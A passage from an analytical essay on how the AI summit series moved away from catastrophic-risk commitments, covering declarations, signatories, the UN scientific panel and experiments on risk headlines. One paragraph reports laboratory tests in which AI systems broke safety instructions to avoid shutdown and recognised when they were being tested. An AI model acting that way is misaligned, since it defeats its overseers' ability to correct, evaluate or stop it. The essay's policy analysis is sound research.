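Changes of government and host explain the reduced attention to catastrophic risk better than wider agendas do. Anne Bouverot, who ran the Paris summit for France, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the summit, and his vice president used it to attack excessive regulation. India, a later host, wanted AI to serve development. Hosts with these priorities would probably have written less about catastrophe even with a narrow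 agenda, and may have chosen a wide one because they did not consider catastrophe the main problem.

The drafts give this explanation some support. The thresholds were gone from the Paris text before leaders arrived, so dropping them was not a last-minute concession. Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft from eight days before the New Delhi summit, contains the same security paragraph as the final declaration. This suggests that hosts and officials decided the matter earlier, though governments may have bargained over versions that never became public.

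The same change was happening outside the summits. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying AI safety claims, notes that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and that the United States replaced its safety institute later that year. According to the paper, both countries moved away from testing for catastrophic risk as the main public theme, but each change had an independent cause.

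A more reassuring possibility is that safety work moved to specialists. Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report that has continued even though the summits have changed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) involved more than 100 experts and an advisory panel that included representatives nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Leaders may see less need to discuss catastrophic risks when experts are already doing so in detail.

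This explains only part of the change, because scientists can estimate a danger but cannot commit governments to a limit. If the work had moved to specialists, they would have taken over the thresholds and returned them to governments for a decision. Instead, developers mostly set their own thresholds, even under the EU's Code of Practice.

Four summits with different hosts are not enough evidence to separate these causes cleanly, but the Seoul text and the early drafts suggest that governments' priorities mattered more than the number of subjects. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. If it keeps growth and development on the agenda but brings back the thresholds, the wider agenda will seem less likely to have been the obstacle. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) similarly recommends making advanced AI either the only theme or a core track within a broader programme.

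Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcome the move away from the earlier focus on existential threats to humanity. People who consider those threats remote can reasonably see the Paris agenda as correcting an imbalance. They have less reason to be satisfied with the result, since the draft offered little on present harms beyond further study and discussion.

### More signatories and weaker terms

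Participation grew as the safety language weakened. About three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as the Bletchley one. Some reports put the New Delhi number at 91 countries, but IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) explains that this total includes international organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU. The remaining endorsement came from the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

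Each new participant is also another potential veto, as is each extra domestic body that must approve a linked package. If every government had an independent 1 per cent chance of insisting that a sentence on loss of control be deleted, the sentence would have a 75 per cent chance of surviving among 28 governments and a 41 per cent chance among 89.

For catastrophic risk, which countries endorse a declaration matters more than how many do. The United States and China had both endorsed the Bletchley declaration, so the New Delhi summit added no leading AI power that had never endorsed one before.

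| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Paris also shows that weak safety terms do not guarantee wide support. CEPA reports that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign because they thought the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security. The added subjects may also have reduced support. Before the summit, Transformer reported doubts that the Trump administration would accept the emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. In this case, widening the agenda may have lost the support of the country with the most advanced AI companies while failing to protect the safety terms.

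The United States accepted the New Delhi text. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told AFP that this showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the acceptance more mildly, as a sign that the United States may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal global governance.

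Whether the wide agenda diluted commitments on catastrophic risk depends on what these governments would have signed otherwise. The Trump administration might have rejected a New Delhi declaration with strict thresholds, in which case the wide agenda did little to weaken the outcome. But seven months later it agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. It was therefore willing to make some commitments on severe risk in a narrow setting, and the vague declaration it signed may not have been the most it would have accepted.

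### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has given a panel of scientists a broad mandate to assess AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote in August 2025, created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and must publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy, but it cannot impose binding rules.

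The resolution limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI. The panel can study whether a commercial model would help a terrorist make a weapon, but not how an army uses AI. This exclusion probably made agreement easier. It also leaves out the subject on which American and Chinese leaders have agreed twice, on nuclear weapons in 2024 and on military decisions in 2026.

The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue first met in Geneva. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven domains, including health, jobs, human rights, culture and security, yet it is much more direct about severe risk than the New Delhi declaration from five months earlier. The panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

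The panel also found that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it improves (United Nations, 2026).

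A wide mandate therefore does not have to push catastrophic risk aside. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so no government could force a deletion by refusing to sign. The choice of chairs probably mattered too. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and a panel with different chairs might have chosen another emphasis.

The panel keeps this independence partly because it has no power over policy. Its mandate is to inform governments without telling them what to do, so it can report that methods of control are missing but cannot require a developer to wait until they exist. Its report shows that a broad scientific assessment can still give catastrophic risk a place, but not that governments would give safety priority when a rule would require them to give something up.

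### Headlines and public concern

People who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, often worry about the opposite kind of crowding out, in which talk of human extinction distracts the public from damage AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this fear in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

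Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on either the existential risks of AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

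The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about existential risk, compared with those who read nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
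| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Reading about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about it and did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. The correction for multiple testing matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, about three or four tests would be expected to look significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

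Only one result in the table points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The difference did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. The published figures for that study imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

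These findings apply to one brief exposure to headlines. Months of alarming coverage might have a different effect, and journalists who write about extinction have less time to investigate hiring software. The rating scales let people express strong concern about both dangers, but a government with one team of AI specialists has to divide its time.

Participants in one study were consistently more worried about immediate risks than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in a test on 1,063 people, that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction. Campaigners could use present harms to build support for AI regulation in general. But legislators who respond to fears about jobs may pass laws on jobs, which would not stop a model from helping someone make a bioweapon.

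### From public opinion to a treaty

A citizen can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about bias. But negotiators have only a few days, a small staff and partners who can each block a sentence. Two aims that a voter can support together can therefore compete in a treaty, especially if one government will accept only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the claim that warnings about catastrophe distract the public, but it does not settle whether an agenda full of trade and development distracts negotiators from catastrophe.

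The study also tested how warnings about catastrophe affect concern about other harms, whereas critics of the summits fear that attention to other harms will reduce concern about catastrophe. It included no messages about chip exports, tariffs or rivalry with China. Such messages might change opinion differently, because someone who supports safety tests could still oppose offering chips in exchange for them.

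A conjoint experiment would test this more directly. Researchers would show each participant pairs of imaginary AI treaties and ask which one they preferred. The treaties would vary at random in whether they required safety tests, loosened chip controls, protected human rights and included China. If participants chose 55 per cent of the treaties that did not loosen chip controls and 45 per cent of those that did, loosening the controls would have reduced a treaty's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. Randomising the terms would avoid the selection problem in studies of real agreements.

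The researchers could also check whether a human-rights clause won over some voters while losing others, and whether people still supported the safety tests when a rival received something in return. The results would help a government judge whether a linked treaty could survive a vote in its legislature. They would be much less useful for predicting Beijing's response or which safety terms officials would give up to keep the rest of a package together.
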